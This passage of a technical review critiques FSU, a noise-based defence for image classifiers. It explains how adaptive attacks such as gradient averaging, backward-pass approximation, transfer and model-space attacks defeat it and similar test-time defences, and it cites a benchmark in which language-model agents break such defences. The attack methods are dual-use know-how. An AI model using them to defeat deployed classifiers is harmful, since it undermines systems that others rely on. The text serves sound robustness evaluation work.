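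That is enough for a deterministic network, because the same image always produces the same scores. FSU, however, changes the scores at every pass. If the correct and the wrong class have equal scores on average, fresh noise restores the correct label about half the time. Even noise far too weak to repair anything would therefore raise accuracy from near zero to around 50%.

It can go higher than that, because the attack keeps the smallest perturbation that has ever worked, and with a random network a perturbation may work once by luck. Suppose that the correct class still leads on average and that Gaussian noise makes the lead vary. The table shows what happens if the search makes 100 attempts with perturbations of about this strength:

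| Average lead of the correct class, in standard deviations of the noise | Wrong label in one pass | Wrong label at least once in 100 passes | Correct label in a fresh pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | nearly 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | nearly 100% | 69% |
| 1 | 16% | nearly 100% | 84% |
| 2 | 2% | 90% | 98% |

In the last row, the attack will probably record a success with a perturbation that fails 98% of the time. When the network classifies the saved image again, the evaluation counts the result as a correction by the defence. The reported range of 64% to 84% is well within what this artefact could produce. This is an inference from how the attack works, and the paper does not break the result down in a way that would confirm it.

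FSU might still make the attacker's job a little harder, because fooling the network reliably takes a larger perturbation, one that pushes the image further past the boundary. Suppose that the correct class leads by 5 on a clean image, that the lead falls in proportion to the length of the perturbation, and that the noise in the lead has a standard deviation of 0.5. A wrong label in 95% of passes requires an average lead of about −0.82, so the perturbation must be 16% longer than without noise. That would be a real but modest improvement, but in a table of results, accuracy would jump from almost nothing to most of the test set.

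A simple check would be to rerun the attack with a higher κ. If a κ of 1 gave the wrong class an average lead of 1 in this example, fresh noise would restore the correct label only 2% of the time. A second check would be to replace FSU with a small amount of unstructured noise. If accuracy rose by a similar amount, the gain would not depend on feature statistics.

### When attacked images score better than clean ones

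Some of the reported accuracies are higher on attacked images than on clean ones. In one case on CIFAR-100, the network classified 59.0% of the attacked images correctly and 58.8% of the clean images. The authors do not explain this.

An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a deterministic network's robust accuracy should never exceed its clean accuracy. Robust accuracy can be higher for harmless reasons when the network is random. The clean and attacked images received different random draws of noise, and the difference in accuracy is only 20 images in a test set of 10,000. An attack may also alter an image that the network already misclassified and accidentally cause the network to classify it correctly.

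Even if chance explains the extra 0.2 points, the attack had no measurable effect on accuracy. Either the defence undid every perturbation perfectly or the attack never found a useful one. FSU is unlikely to have undone them all, because its average output is the attacked feature map. It is more likely that the attack failed, and a stronger attack should have been tested.

### Why did AutoAttack show almost no gain?

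AutoAttack stays within the budget and searches much harder than ten-step PGD. Fine-tuning with FSU raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.8% to 47.1% at best, a difference of 30 images if the evaluation used all 10,000 test images. The researchers ran their strong-attack experiments only once, and picking the best of several noise settings tends to select a lucky run. Some of the difference may also come from the extra training, unless the baseline received the same amount. With more noise, accuracy fell from 46.8% to 45.4%, a drop of about 140 images that is harder to attribute to chance.

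The authors attribute the weak result to random resampling, which they say discards the direction in which the statistics should move and so leaves FSU vulnerable to targeted attacks. A targeted attack pushes an image towards one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. AutoAttack's standard version includes targeted attacks that try several wrong classes in turn.

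This explanation has some merit, because FSU's noise has no preferred direction and so cannot oppose a consistent push. But an untargeted attack also pushes consistently, in whatever direction raises the loss. It is unclear why random noise should undo that push but not one towards a named class.

The simpler explanation is that FSU never provided much of a gain. Taking ten small steps along noisy gradients and stopping a search at the boundary could both make the noise look effective, and a stronger attack removed most of the apparent gain. The same happened to many of the defences that Croce and Hein re-evaluated.

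The two explanations make different predictions when the kind of attack and its strength vary separately:

| Attack on the same FSU network | If targeted attacks are the weakness | If the first tests were too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ten small steps | Large gain | Large gain |
| Targeted, ten small steps | Little gain | Large gain |
| Untargeted, many steps with averaged gradients | Large gain | Little gain |
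| Targeted, many steps with averaged gradients | Little gain | Little gain |

The PGD result belongs in the first row, and the AutoAttack result is closest to the last. Both explanations predict the same thing in those rows, so the published numbers don't show which explanation is right. Results for the two middle rows could help distinguish them. The third row is the more important of the two, since a large gain there would mean that FSU protects against at least one kind of serious attack.

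The experiment would have to use the same networks throughout. The PGD figures come from a naturally trained network and the AutoAttack figures from one that had already been adversarially trained, so the networks may explain some of the difference. An adversarially trained network has less to gain from a defence, and fine-tuning may have changed how it responds to noise. The quickest test would be to run AutoAttack on the naturally trained FSU network. If accuracy fell from 69.0% to a few per cent, the original gain was an artefact of the attack.

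AutoAttack could also be too harsh on FSU. It counts an error under any one of its attacks as a failure, so a random network has a new chance to fail at every check. An image that the network classifies correctly in 90% of passes would survive four independent checks only 66% of the time, even if the attacks had no effect. The 47.1% could therefore understate how often FSU is right in a single pass. Classifying the finished adversarial images many times with fresh noise would measure this effect. Combined with attacks that aim for a reliable error, it would also prevent the opposite mistake of overstating FSU's accuracy because an attack stopped at a weak perturbation after one lucky draw.

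### How 69% compares with the best robust networks

Taken at face value, FSU's 69.0% would put a naturally trained network close to the best that adversarial training has achieved. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of more than 120 models, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack under fixed conditions. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists three of its entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255: 71.1% (Peng and colleagues, 2023), 70.7% (Wang and colleagues, 2023) and 66.1% (Gowal and colleagues, 2021). Because the list is partial, the current record may be higher than 71.1%. All three models are wide residual networks with 70 layers, far larger than the 18-layer networks common in this literature.

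The 69.0% and 71.1% figures can't be meaningfully compared, because the first comes from ten steps of PGD and the second from AutoAttack. On AutoAttack, the fine-tuned FSU network scores 47.1%, which is 24 points below the highest of these entries and more than 12 points below the 59.53% of a 2019 model that RobustBench uses as an example in its software instructions. Much of that gap reflects the size and training of the original networks, which are separate from FSU, and FSU could not be expected to close it. FSU itself contributed the 0.3 points.

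FSU could not simply be submitted for a ranking either, because the leaderboard requires a network to give the same output every time it processes the same image. This is one of its restrictions meant to keep out defences that only make gradient-based attacks ineffective. For models where AutoAttack may still overestimate robustness, *RobustBench* invites outside researchers to submit the results of adaptive attacks.

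## What can an attacker who knows the defence do?

FSU did well against attacks that are poorly suited to randomised networks. An attacker who knows about the noise can average it out, simplify the gradient calculation, attack the network with the module switched off, or avoid gradients. All these techniques are older than FSU, and researchers have used them to break many defences that had looked robust.

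### Obfuscated gradients

A gradient-based attack only works if the gradient points towards a higher loss. Athalye and colleagues call gradients obfuscated when the design of a defence makes them useless for this purpose. The attack then fails even though adversarial inputs still exist within the budget, and the network looks robust. They describe three causes:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step that is numerically unstable or has no derivative.
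- Stochastic gradients change with the defence's random draws, so a single draw gives a poor estimate.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long calculations, such as running a network repeatedly on its own output.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

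One of the six, stochastic activation pruning, is closely related to FSU. While the network classifies an image, it randomly sets some activations to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. Its inventors had tested it by taking one gradient step based on one random draw. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten draws at each. They also had to fix exploding gradients, which came from dividing by numbers close to zero. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 9% with a budget of about 4/255 and to 0% with 8/255. Accuracy at 8/255 was below 10% even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong in ten passes out of ten, so lucky draws do not explain the result.

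Some test results suggest that a defence obfuscates gradients. One-step attacks may beat iterative ones, or attacks without access to the model may beat white-box attacks. Random search may find adversarial inputs that gradient-based attacks missed, or a larger budget may not help the attacker. An attack with no budget limit may also fail on some images, although accuracy should fall to zero because the attacker could replace each image with one from another class.

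FSU shows this last sign, because networks using it kept up to 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the unlimited Carlini-Wagner attack. But PGD was more effective than one-step FGSM against the naturally trained FSU network, as it should be. Passing such checks is only weak evidence of robustness, as parametric noise injection showed.

### Averaging the gradient over many draws

Against a random network, the attacker wants to raise the average loss over all possible draws. The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients, so a sample of k draws gives an estimate:

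gradient of the average loss ≈ (1/k) · (gradient for draw 1 + … + gradient for draw k).

If the noise in a single gradient has standard deviation s, the noise in the average of k draws has standard deviation s/√k. Averaging 30 draws therefore cuts the noise by a factor of about 5.5, and averaging 100 cuts it by a factor of 10.

In the earlier example of a pixel, a single noisy gradient had the right sign 60% of the time. If the noise is Gaussian, averaging has this effect over the same ten steps:

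| Draws per step | Noise left in the gradient | Steps in the right direction | Average progress after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 1.6/255 |
| 10 | 32% | 79% | 4.6/255 |
| 30 | 18% | 92% | 6.7/255 |
| 100 | 10% | 99% | 7.9/255 |

Taking more small steps also helps, because errors at different steps partly cancel. A tester can try both methods and increase the numbers until accuracy stops falling.

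A common way to get 30 draws in one pass is to fill a batch with 30 copies of the image, but this fails with FSU. FSU adds no noise when all the images in a batch are identical, so a tester who did this would be attacking the network without the module. Repeating the whole batch 30 times avoids the problem, because repetition does not change how much the statistics vary between images. Test-batch normalisation needs the same precaution, because a batch of copies would have a different mean and standard deviation from the original batch.

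### Simplifying the backward pass

Backward-pass approximation lets an attacker estimate gradients through steps that have no useful derivative. Suppose a defence applies a step g to the image before the classifier f, and g changes the image only slightly. Since g(x) is close to x, the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1. The attack computes g(x) exactly, takes the gradient of f at that point, and uses it as the gradient of the whole system.

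Athalye and colleagues broke thermometer encoding with a version of this method. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter pixels. The row changes in jumps, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attack replaced the jumps with smooth ramps, but only when computing gradients. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell to 0%, compared with 50% under the inventors' own attack. Using the ramps in the forward pass as well made the attack many times less effective.

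The defences that change feature statistics are mostly differentiable, but an approximation can still give an attacker a more useful gradient than the exact one. RobustNorm divides by a power of the range, which depends only on the largest and smallest values in the batch. The range's gradient therefore contains no information about how the other values might affect the range later in the attack. An attacker could compute the gradient as if the layer used the standard deviation instead.

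FSU divides by each map's standard deviation, which is close to zero in a channel that barely responds to an image, so gradients could explode as they did in stochastic activation pruning. The attacker can avoid this by keeping the noise in the forward pass and treating the module as the identity in the backward pass. This is a natural choice because FSU's output equals its input on average.

For one important network, this approximation should be almost exact. According to *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, the naturally trained CIFAR-10 network had the module after its fourth convolution block during attacks and predictions. In a standard 18-layer ResNet, only two steps follow. The network averages each feature map, then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these averages. The average of a rebuilt map is simply its new mean, so the noise on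 the standard deviation has no effect. The score for a class becomes

noisy score = score without the module + α · Σ (w · g · u),

where the sum runs over the channels, w is the class's weight for a channel, g is that channel's random draw, and u is the spread of the channel's means across the batch.

The noise term depends on the image only through u, and one image in a batch of 1,000 hardly affects u. Each class's score therefore has nearly the same gradient whether the module is on or off, though the noise can still change which wrong class the attack targets at a given step.

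This makes noisy gradients a less convincing explanation for the network's 69.0% accuracy under PGD. The loss on confidently classified images may instead have been so close to zero that the computer rounded its gradient to zero. Trying several loss functions would test this. Noisy gradients remain a plausible explanation where the module sits earlier in the network, as it did for MNIST.

### Nine test-time defences under adaptive attack

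Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defences that run an iterative procedure for each input. Seven alter the image, and two alter the network's activations. Three of the nine include random steps, but the study excluded defences that only add randomness, which would have ruled out FSU.

The researchers designed a separate attack for each defence and compared the result with the static network, which is the same classifier without the defence. None of the defences significantly improved on static defences. The table shows the eight tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The ninth, which uses closed-loop control to correct activations, had a robust accuracy of 5.6% at the smaller budget of 2/255.

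| What the defence does at test time | Compute, relative to the static network | Reported accuracy | Re-tested accuracy | Static network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation in one layer | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Changes the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Changes the image to raise confidence in the predicted class | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
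| Changes the image until predictions for two altered copies agree | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Changes the image so that a second network rates it as clean | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Does the same with a network that reads the classifier's activations | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Changes the image using comparisons with other images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adds noise to the image and then removes it in steps | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

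Five of the nine defences used a static network that was already robust. Four of them made it less robust, and the fifth made no difference. Three of the four losses were only one or two points on around 1,000 images, so the evidence that these defences did not help is stronger than the evidence that they did harm. The other four added some robustness to networks that had little or none, but the results were much worse than adversarial training achieves with no extra work at test time.

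The last row of the table is the most relevant to FSU because the defence relies on noise. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) add Gaussian noise to the image, clean it in ten steps with a network trained to remove noise, and average the classifier's predictions over ten such copies. Their strongest attack, which averaged gradients and treated the cleaning steps as the identity in the backward pass, left 69.7% accuracy.

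Croce and colleagues noticed that the cleaning steps were differentiable, so the approximation was unnecessary. They computed the gradient through the full process, averaged 200 such gradients for each step, and ran only ten steps of AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD. Accuracy fell to 33.7%. We can't tell how much of the drop came from the better gradient and how much from the averaging. A longer attack might lower accuracy further.

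### Transfer attacks and attacks without gradients

A transfer attack creates adversarial images using the static network and then tests them on the defended one, so it avoids any obfuscated gradients in the defence. It works well if the defence leaves the network's decisions mostly unchanged, but the software used to create the images can make the test unreliable.

By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the network already misclassified it or if no attack succeeded. This is fine for measuring only the attacked network's accuracy, but in a transfer test, many of the supposedly adversarial images are then clean. The images that AutoAttack changes may also be only just past the decision boundary, because it does not try to increase the wrong class's lead after the label flips.

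For the defence in the first row of the table, AutoAttack left the static network with 53.9% accuracy on 1,000 test images, so it found no successful perturbation for 539 of them and returned those images unchanged. When Croce and colleagues tested the defended network on AutoAttack's output, its accuracy was 60.9%, an apparent gain of seven points. They then ran self-adjusting PGD on every image and kept the perturbation with the highest loss, even if it had not fooled the static network. The defended network's accuracy on these images was 52.2%, below the static network's 53.9%.

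A transfer attack on FSU should aim to give the wrong class a large lead. In the naturally trained CIFAR-10 network, if the batch is held fixed, the average scores over many draws equal the scores with the module off, so a large enough lead without the module will survive most draws with it on. The noise also seems small compared with the leads on ordinary images, since the network classified 91.6% of clean images correctly with the module on. An attack that gives the wrong class a similar lead should therefore usually succeed. PGD can often produce very large leads on naturally trained networks, so this simple attack might be enough to break FSU.

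Black-box attacks provide another check. Square Attack needs only the network's scores, and RayS needs only its labels. Neither uses gradients, so both can reveal obfuscated gradients.

The defence that raises confidence in the predicted class does not change the prediction, so it cannot correct a misclassified image. It can, however, make the loss so flat that attacks based on gradients or scores fail. Its originally reported accuracy was 79.2%, but RayS, with 10,000 queries per image, reduced this to 66.6%, the same as for the static network.

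Black-box attacks are a less conclusive test of FSU because its answers to the same query vary. An attack that compares two candidate images may choose the wrong one by chance. The tester would have to repeat each query many times, and an attack could fail just because the tester repeated the queries too few times.

### A full test of noise on feature statistics

Croce and colleagues recommend combining transfer, black-box and white-box attacks, averaging gradients for defences that use randomness, and designing an adaptive attack for each defence. They say the adaptive attack should be stronger than one that ignores the defence. For two of the nine defences, the original papers reported a weaker adaptive attack, a sign that it had failed.

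A test of FSU could follow these steps, using the original networks and also running each attack with the module off:

1. Average the gradient over 30 fresh draws at each step, then over 100. Let the gradient pass through the whole module, including the calculation of u and v from the batch. Repeat the attack with the identity in the backward pass, in case division by small standard deviations causes problems.

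2. Increase the attack to several hundred steps, with at least ten random starting points. Use several loss functions and target each wrong class in turn. Keep the perturbation with the highest average loss, not the first one that happens to flip the label.

3. Attack the network with the module off until the wrong class has a large lead, and use the resulting images against the full network. Include the attacks that failed. Label-only attacks with repeated queries can then check whether all the gradient-based attacks missed something.

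4. Classify each finished image about 100 times with fresh draws. Report both the average accuracy of a single pass and the accuracy of a majority vote. Use one set of draws to choose the worst perturbation for each image and another to score it, so that lucky draws do not make the attack look effective.

5. Attack one image in an otherwise ordinary batch, then attack the whole batch. In the first case, the attacker may not know the other images and should average over random companions as well as random draws. In the second, the attacker should optimise all the images together, because the perturbations can also change the amount of noise.

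The last step matters because the choice of batch can change the conclusion. One defence in the table compares each image with others, and its released code made those comparisons with attacked images. Tested this way, the defence appeared to help against transfer attacks from the static network. When Croce and colleagues used separate comparison images that were hidden from the attacker, the defence did no better than the static network against transfer attacks.

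Fixing the random draws is a useful control. Croce and colleagues measured 56.4% accuracy on the same defence with fixed draws and 58.4% with varying draws. If FSU's accuracy fell much further with fixed draws that the attacker knew, its gain would come mainly from unpredictability.

FSU would provide some real protection if the network stayed much more accurate with the module on than with it off, even after the tester doubled the draws, steps and restarts.

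The FSU paper reports attacks run with the module on, but none that used gradient averaging, backward-pass approximation or high-confidence transfer. One of its results suggests that stronger attacks would change the findings. Fine-tuning with a noise intensity of 0.7 on the means raised accuracy by 1.1 points under 100-step PGD but lowered it by 0.8 points under AutoAttack.

### Does randomness make attacks too expensive?

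Some defenders accept that an attacker could average out their noise but argue that this would take too much computing power. Cihang Xie and colleagues argued this in 2018 for a defence that randomly resizes an image and places it within a frame of 331 × 331 pixels, with 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The strongest attack they tested used a small, fixed set of these combinations and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They called a stronger attack over many more combinations "computationally impossible".

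Athalye and colleagues drew new random combinations at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. They did not need to cover every combination, because the precision of an average depends on the number of samples and how much they vary. For the same reason, an opinion poll does not need more respondents in a larger country.

Attacking FSU would also take a manageable amount of computation. With 30 draws, 100 steps and ten restarts, an attack needs 30,000 gradients per image. On an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, that is roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations, or several seconds' work for a modern graphics processor. Athalye and colleagues argue that limiting the attacker's computing power is not meaningful at this scale, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than an otherwise equal one that takes one second.

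The extra work matters more when the attacker has no access to the weights and must send every query to a service. If random answers force the attacker to repeat each query 30 times, a 1,000-query attack needs 30,000 queries. The service might charge for these queries, limit them, or detect the unusual traffic. The extra time can also matter if the attacker has to create a perturbation in real time, for example for a moving camera.

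Croce and colleagues suggest that extra computation at test time could become a strength if it adds even more work for the attacker than for the defender. FSU does well on this measure because it adds almost no computation for the defender, while gradient averaging can multiply the attacker's. A defence that needs 176 times the usual computation has to achieve much more to be worthwhile. But FSU loses this advantage if an attacker who has the weights can succeed by attacking the network with the module off, which requires no averaging.

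Randomness can also help an attacker who is allowed to try again. Suppose an adversarial image fools the network in 20% of passes. If the attacker submits it ten times and each pass uses new random draws, the chance of at least one success is 89%. A majority vote over many passes would prevent most of these successes, but it would multiply the computation needed for each input.

### Can AI agents carry out these attacks?

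Adaptive attacks also require skill, because the attacker has to understand each defence and adapt the attack to it. AI agents can already do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences without human help. The best combination of agents broke 37% of defences in their original research code and 87% of those rewritten as simple exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of those in the original code.

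An earlier version of the study, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes where the agents failed. The benchmark includes 51 defence implementations from real research projects, and an agent breaks a defence if it cuts accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy. Agents must complete four steps in order. The best agent in that version, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran 31 of the 51 defended networks, made 22 differentiable, attacked 13 with FGSM and extended the attack to PGD on 11.

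Some of the failures happened because the agent had correctly copied a randomised defence but did not realise it, since the copy's outputs did not exactly match the original's. Obfuscated gradients were a more serious obstacle, because the agent never found the right fix when an attack could follow the gradient but made no progress.

The agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence to run, depending on the model. These results come from 2025 models and probably understate what current agents can do. FSU should be one of the easier targets, because its module is short and differentiable and the attacks needed to test it are standard.

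## Can activations be corrected in other ways at test time?

FSU shifts and stretches each feature map at random, without estimating the clean values. Other defences choose a correction for each input. Closed-loop control moves activations towards values typical of clean images. Dent tunes the normalisation layers until the network's predictions are confident. A method based on stochastic resonance averages the features of many shifted copies of an image. Each defence gained tens of percentage points in some of its authors' tests. Under stronger attacks, closed-loop control and Dent lost most or nearly all of their gains. The stochastic resonance method kept about two-thirds of its gains, but only its authors have tested it, and they ran only one adaptive experiment.

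### Moving activations back towards normal values

Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, treat a network's layers as successive moments in a process that a controller can steer. If xₜ is the list of activations entering layer t, and Fₜ is the layer's calculation, the defended network computes

xₜ₊₁ = Fₜ(xₜ + uₜ),

where uₜ is a list of offsets. In an ordinary network the offsets are all zero.

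Choosing the offsets requires knowing where clean activations normally lie. The authors assume clean activations lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are activations. They passed 5,000 clean training images through a 20-layer ResNet, recorded the values at the input and at four later points, and fitted a surface to each set. One version uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most and gives a flat surface. The other mostly uses small autoencoders, networks that can fit a curved surface by learning to compress and rebuild their input.

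Let Eₜ(x) be the version of x that lies on the surface. For each test image, the defence looks for offsets that minimise

Σₜ [ ‖Eₜ(xₜ) − xₜ‖² + c · ‖uₜ‖² ].

The first term measures the distance from the surface, and the second discourages large offsets. Neither term uses the correct label, because it is unknown at test time.

If a layer has just two activations, and they are always equal for clean images, the surface is a straight line. When an attack moves (3, 3) to (4, 2), the defence moves the activations back to the nearest point on the line, which is (3, 3), and so removes the perturbation completely. But if the attack moves (3, 3) to (4, 4), the activations are still on the line, so the defence does not change them.

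The same limit appears in the paper's error formula. For linear layers that preserve lengths, the squared error after t layers is

α²ᵗ · a² + b², with α = c/(1 + c),

where a is the length of the part of the perturbation perpendicular to the surface and b is the length of the part along it. With c = 0.25, a = 3 and b = 1, the squared error falls from 10 to 1.36 after one layer and 1.01 after two. The part along the surface never shrinks. Chen and colleagues expect the perpendicular part to dominate in adversarial attacks, but an attacker who knows the surface can aim along it.

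On CIFAR-10, the flat version lowered the clean accuracy of a naturally trained network from 92% to 88%. Under 20-step PGD, it raised accuracy from 0% to 50% with a budget of 2/255, to 31% with 4/255 and to 11% with 8/255. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy was 75% or 76% at all three budgets. That attack stops just past the decision boundary, so a larger budget makes little difference and a slight correction can restore the correct label.

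The error formula does not explain most of these gains. It comes from an analysis that corrects each layer separately. In the paper's comparison, that simpler method reached only 4% under PGD at 2/255, while optimising the offsets of all the layers together reached 50%.

### Why an adaptive attack was feasible

Chen and colleagues argued that an attacker who knows the network and all the fitted surfaces would need a perturbation that leaves the activations exactly on the surface at every layer, so that the defence has nothing to correct. Gradient-based attacks are not guaranteed to find one, and Chen and colleagues called a search backwards through the layers "extremely costly".

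But an attack can succeed even when the offsets are far from zero, as long as they fail to restore the correct label. If an attack puts the correct class 3 points behind another class and the offsets recover only 1 point, the network still gives the wrong answer.

Croce and colleagues also got a usable gradient for the attack without much difficulty. They ran the defence on the current image, kept the offsets it chose, and treated them as constants when computing the gradient of the final forward pass. This is easy because the offsets are added to the activations. The resulting gradient ignores how the offsets would change with the image, but the attack can recompute them at every step.

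The original networks were not public and the paper left some settings out, so Croce and colleagues trained their own 20-layer ResNet and searched for settings that worked. Their version had a clean accuracy of 89.1%. With a budget of 2/255, they measured:

| Attack | Accuracy with closed-loop control |
|---|---|
| 20-step PGD computed on the plain network | 34.5% |
| 20-step PGD with the approximate gradient | 9.5% |
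| Self-adjusting PGD with the approximate gradient | 5.6% |

The plain network scored 0%. Knowing the defence let the attacker remove more than four-fifths of the gain, though the original network might have kept a few more percentage points, since the reproduction started below the published 50%.

Chen and colleagues tried one attack designed for defences of this type. The attack searches for perturbations that stay on the surface of normal images. The defence could not detect any part of the perturbation at the input, but it could detect part of it in the hidden layers, and it raised accuracy from 1% to 78%. This is an advantage over cleaning only the input. However, this test does not replace an adaptive attack, because staying on the surface at the input gives the attacker no control over what happens at the later layers.

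In a follow-up paper, *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, the same researchers (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022) acknowledge that the correction only seems adaptive and in effect gives the classifier a new set of fixed decision boundaries. This weakens the argument that correcting each input separately makes the network hard to attack, but they argue that the new boundaries lie further from the images. They consider a flat surface with r dimensions inside a space with d dimensions, and a linear classifier with a random boundary. The ratio of the smallest perturbation that changes the label to the distance to the boundary along the surface is, on average, at most √(r/d). With r = 100 and d = 10,000, it is at most a tenth, so blocking every direction off the surface could force the attacker to use a perturbation ten times as large.

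Trained classifiers don't have random boundaries, and a fitted surface only approximates the true one. In the reproduction of the 2021 method, perturbations of at most 2/255 still fooled the network on most images. The follow-up also calls its training "attack-agnostic", meaning that it uses only clean data. The defender therefore doesn't have to predict the attack, but an attacker can still study the defence.

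### Tuning the normalisation layers for confidence

Dent, the defence that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2021, works on the batch-normalisation layers. Its name is short for defensive entropy minimisation. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is:

H = −Σ p · log p,

where the sum runs over the classes and p is the probability the network gives to each. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 prediction has an entropy of 0.33.

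For each batch of 128 images, Dent re-estimates the means and variances and takes a gradient step on the layers' scales and shifts (γ and β) to lower the entropy of the predictions. It repeats this up to 30 times, then resets everything before the next batch. A stronger version, Dent+, uses a separate γ and β for each image and needs only six steps. For naturally trained networks, Dent can also blur the image and tune the amount of blur in the same way.

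Lower entropy means a more confident prediction, but not necessarily a correct one. If the method adjusted the scores of two classes directly, each small step would favour whichever class was already ahead, so a misclassified image would become more confidently misclassified. Changing γ and β affects many features at once, so the label can change, but not necessarily to the correct one, because the entropy doesn't depend on which label is correct.

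The reported gains were nevertheless large. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Carmon and colleagues (2019), accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 59.5% to 74.7% with Dent and 82.3% with Dent+. The Dent+ figure is close to the network's clean accuracy of 89.6%. Two other networks gained 23 and 29 points with Dent+.

New feature statistics had little to do with it. Wang and colleagues switched the parts of Dent on separately and ran AutoAttack on each version:

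| What Dent updates | Naturally trained, 1.5/255 | Adversarially trained, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 43.8% |
| Means and variances | 11.7% | 41.8% |
| γ and β | 16.8% | 49.9% |
| Both | 21.2% | 50.4% |

Re-estimating the statistics alone made the adversarially trained network slightly worse. For the naturally trained network, blur mattered more than either kind of update. A fixed blur raised accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, and tuned blur with ten steps of Dent raised it to 45.4%. Tuning also reduced the blur's harm to accuracy on ordinary images, which was 92.5% instead of about 86%.

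Wang and colleagues attribute Dent's success to changing the network after the attacker has computed a gradient on it, which leaves the gradient one step out of date. They argue that this differs from obfuscated gradients because Dent is deterministic, differentiable and effective even after a single step. But an out-of-date gradient causes the attacker much the same problem as an obfuscated one. And because Dent is deterministic and resets after each batch, an attacker who has the weights and the batch can run it and see how it will change the network.

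They also tried to get around the updates by running AutoAttack on the static network and giving the resulting images to Dent. With the naturally trained network, accuracy on these images was 11.6% for the static version and 82.5% for Dent. This may overstate Dent's robustness, because AutoAttack's images are often only just past the decision boundary, where a small change to γ and β can be enough to correct them.

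### Attacking a network that adapts to the attack

Defences like Dent are called transductive, because they use the test inputs themselves to produce the network that will classify those inputs. Let D(B) be the network that a defence produces from a batch B. The attacker wants a perturbed batch that gives

the largest loss of D(B) on B.

B appears twice, so every change to the images also changes the network they have to fool.

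In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) first attacked the current network, ran the defence on the result, attacked the new network, and repeated these steps. But suppose that perturbation P fools network 1 but makes the defence produce network 2, while perturbation Q fools network 2 but makes the defence produce network 1. The attack then alternates between P and Q and never succeeds.

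Their Greedy Model Space Attack avoids this by remembering all the networks it has seen:

1. Start with the static network.
2. Use PGD to find perturbations that raise the loss on all the networks collected so far. One version maximises the average loss, and the other maximises the lowest.
3. Run the defence on the perturbed batch and add the network it produces to the collection.
4. Repeat, then keep the batch that did the most damage to the network the defence produced from it.

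In the example, once the attack has collected networks 1 and 2, it looks for a perturbation that fools both. This perturbation has a good chance of fooling the next network too, because adversarial inputs often transfer between similar networks. The attack never has to differentiate through the defence's own optimisation.

The researchers tested Dent+ on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255. They ran 100-step PGD 14 times per image and kept the result with the most confident wrong answer. The table gives results for five of the seven adversarially trained networks they tested, each named after the first author of the paper that introduced it.

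| Network | Static network, AutoAttack | Dent+, AutoAttack on the whole defence | Dent+, AutoAttack images from the static network | Dent+, confident PGD images from the static network | Dent+, Greedy Model Space Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | 58.0% | 78.8% | 64.4% | 59.5% | 59.6% |
| Carmon | 57.3% | 80.1% | 61.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% |
| Hendrycks | 51.8% | 77.2% | 58.4% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
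| Wong | 42.4% | 69.7% | 48.9% | 44.1% | 44.3% |
| Ding | 39.7% | 62.8% | 44.8% | 39.9% | 39.1% |

Under the strongest attack on each of the seven networks, Dent's effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4 points. These gains may be overstated, because the attacks that worked best on Dent all used only PGD, while the static networks were tested with the full AutoAttack.

When PGD on the static network aimed for confident errors, it did as much damage to Dent as the new attack, without using any knowledge of Dent. AutoAttack on the whole defence left accuracy about 20 points higher, which is a typical sign of misleading gradients, whatever their cause.

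Keeping earlier networks helps an attack much more when the defence changes the network more. Jiefeng Chen and colleagues tested a defence that trains a new network for each set of attacked images, so that the features of those images resemble those of the training images. On CIFAR-10, it kept 60.5% accuracy under transferred PGD and 54.0% under the alternating attack. The Greedy Model Space Attack, which keeps the earlier networks, cut accuracy to 5.5%. Dent changes only γ and β for a few steps, so its networks stay close to the static one and a simple transfer attack is enough.

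Dent is weaker still if the attacker can choose the order of the images. The researchers attacked up to 256 images at a time, sorted them by label and submitted them in batches of 128, so that each batch contained only about half the classes. All seven networks were then 2.5 to 7.7 points less accurate than their static versions. One likely reason is that Dent+ also rewards spreading predictions evenly over all ten classes. When half the classes are missing, this reward pushes some images towards the wrong classes.

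### Averaging features over shifted copies

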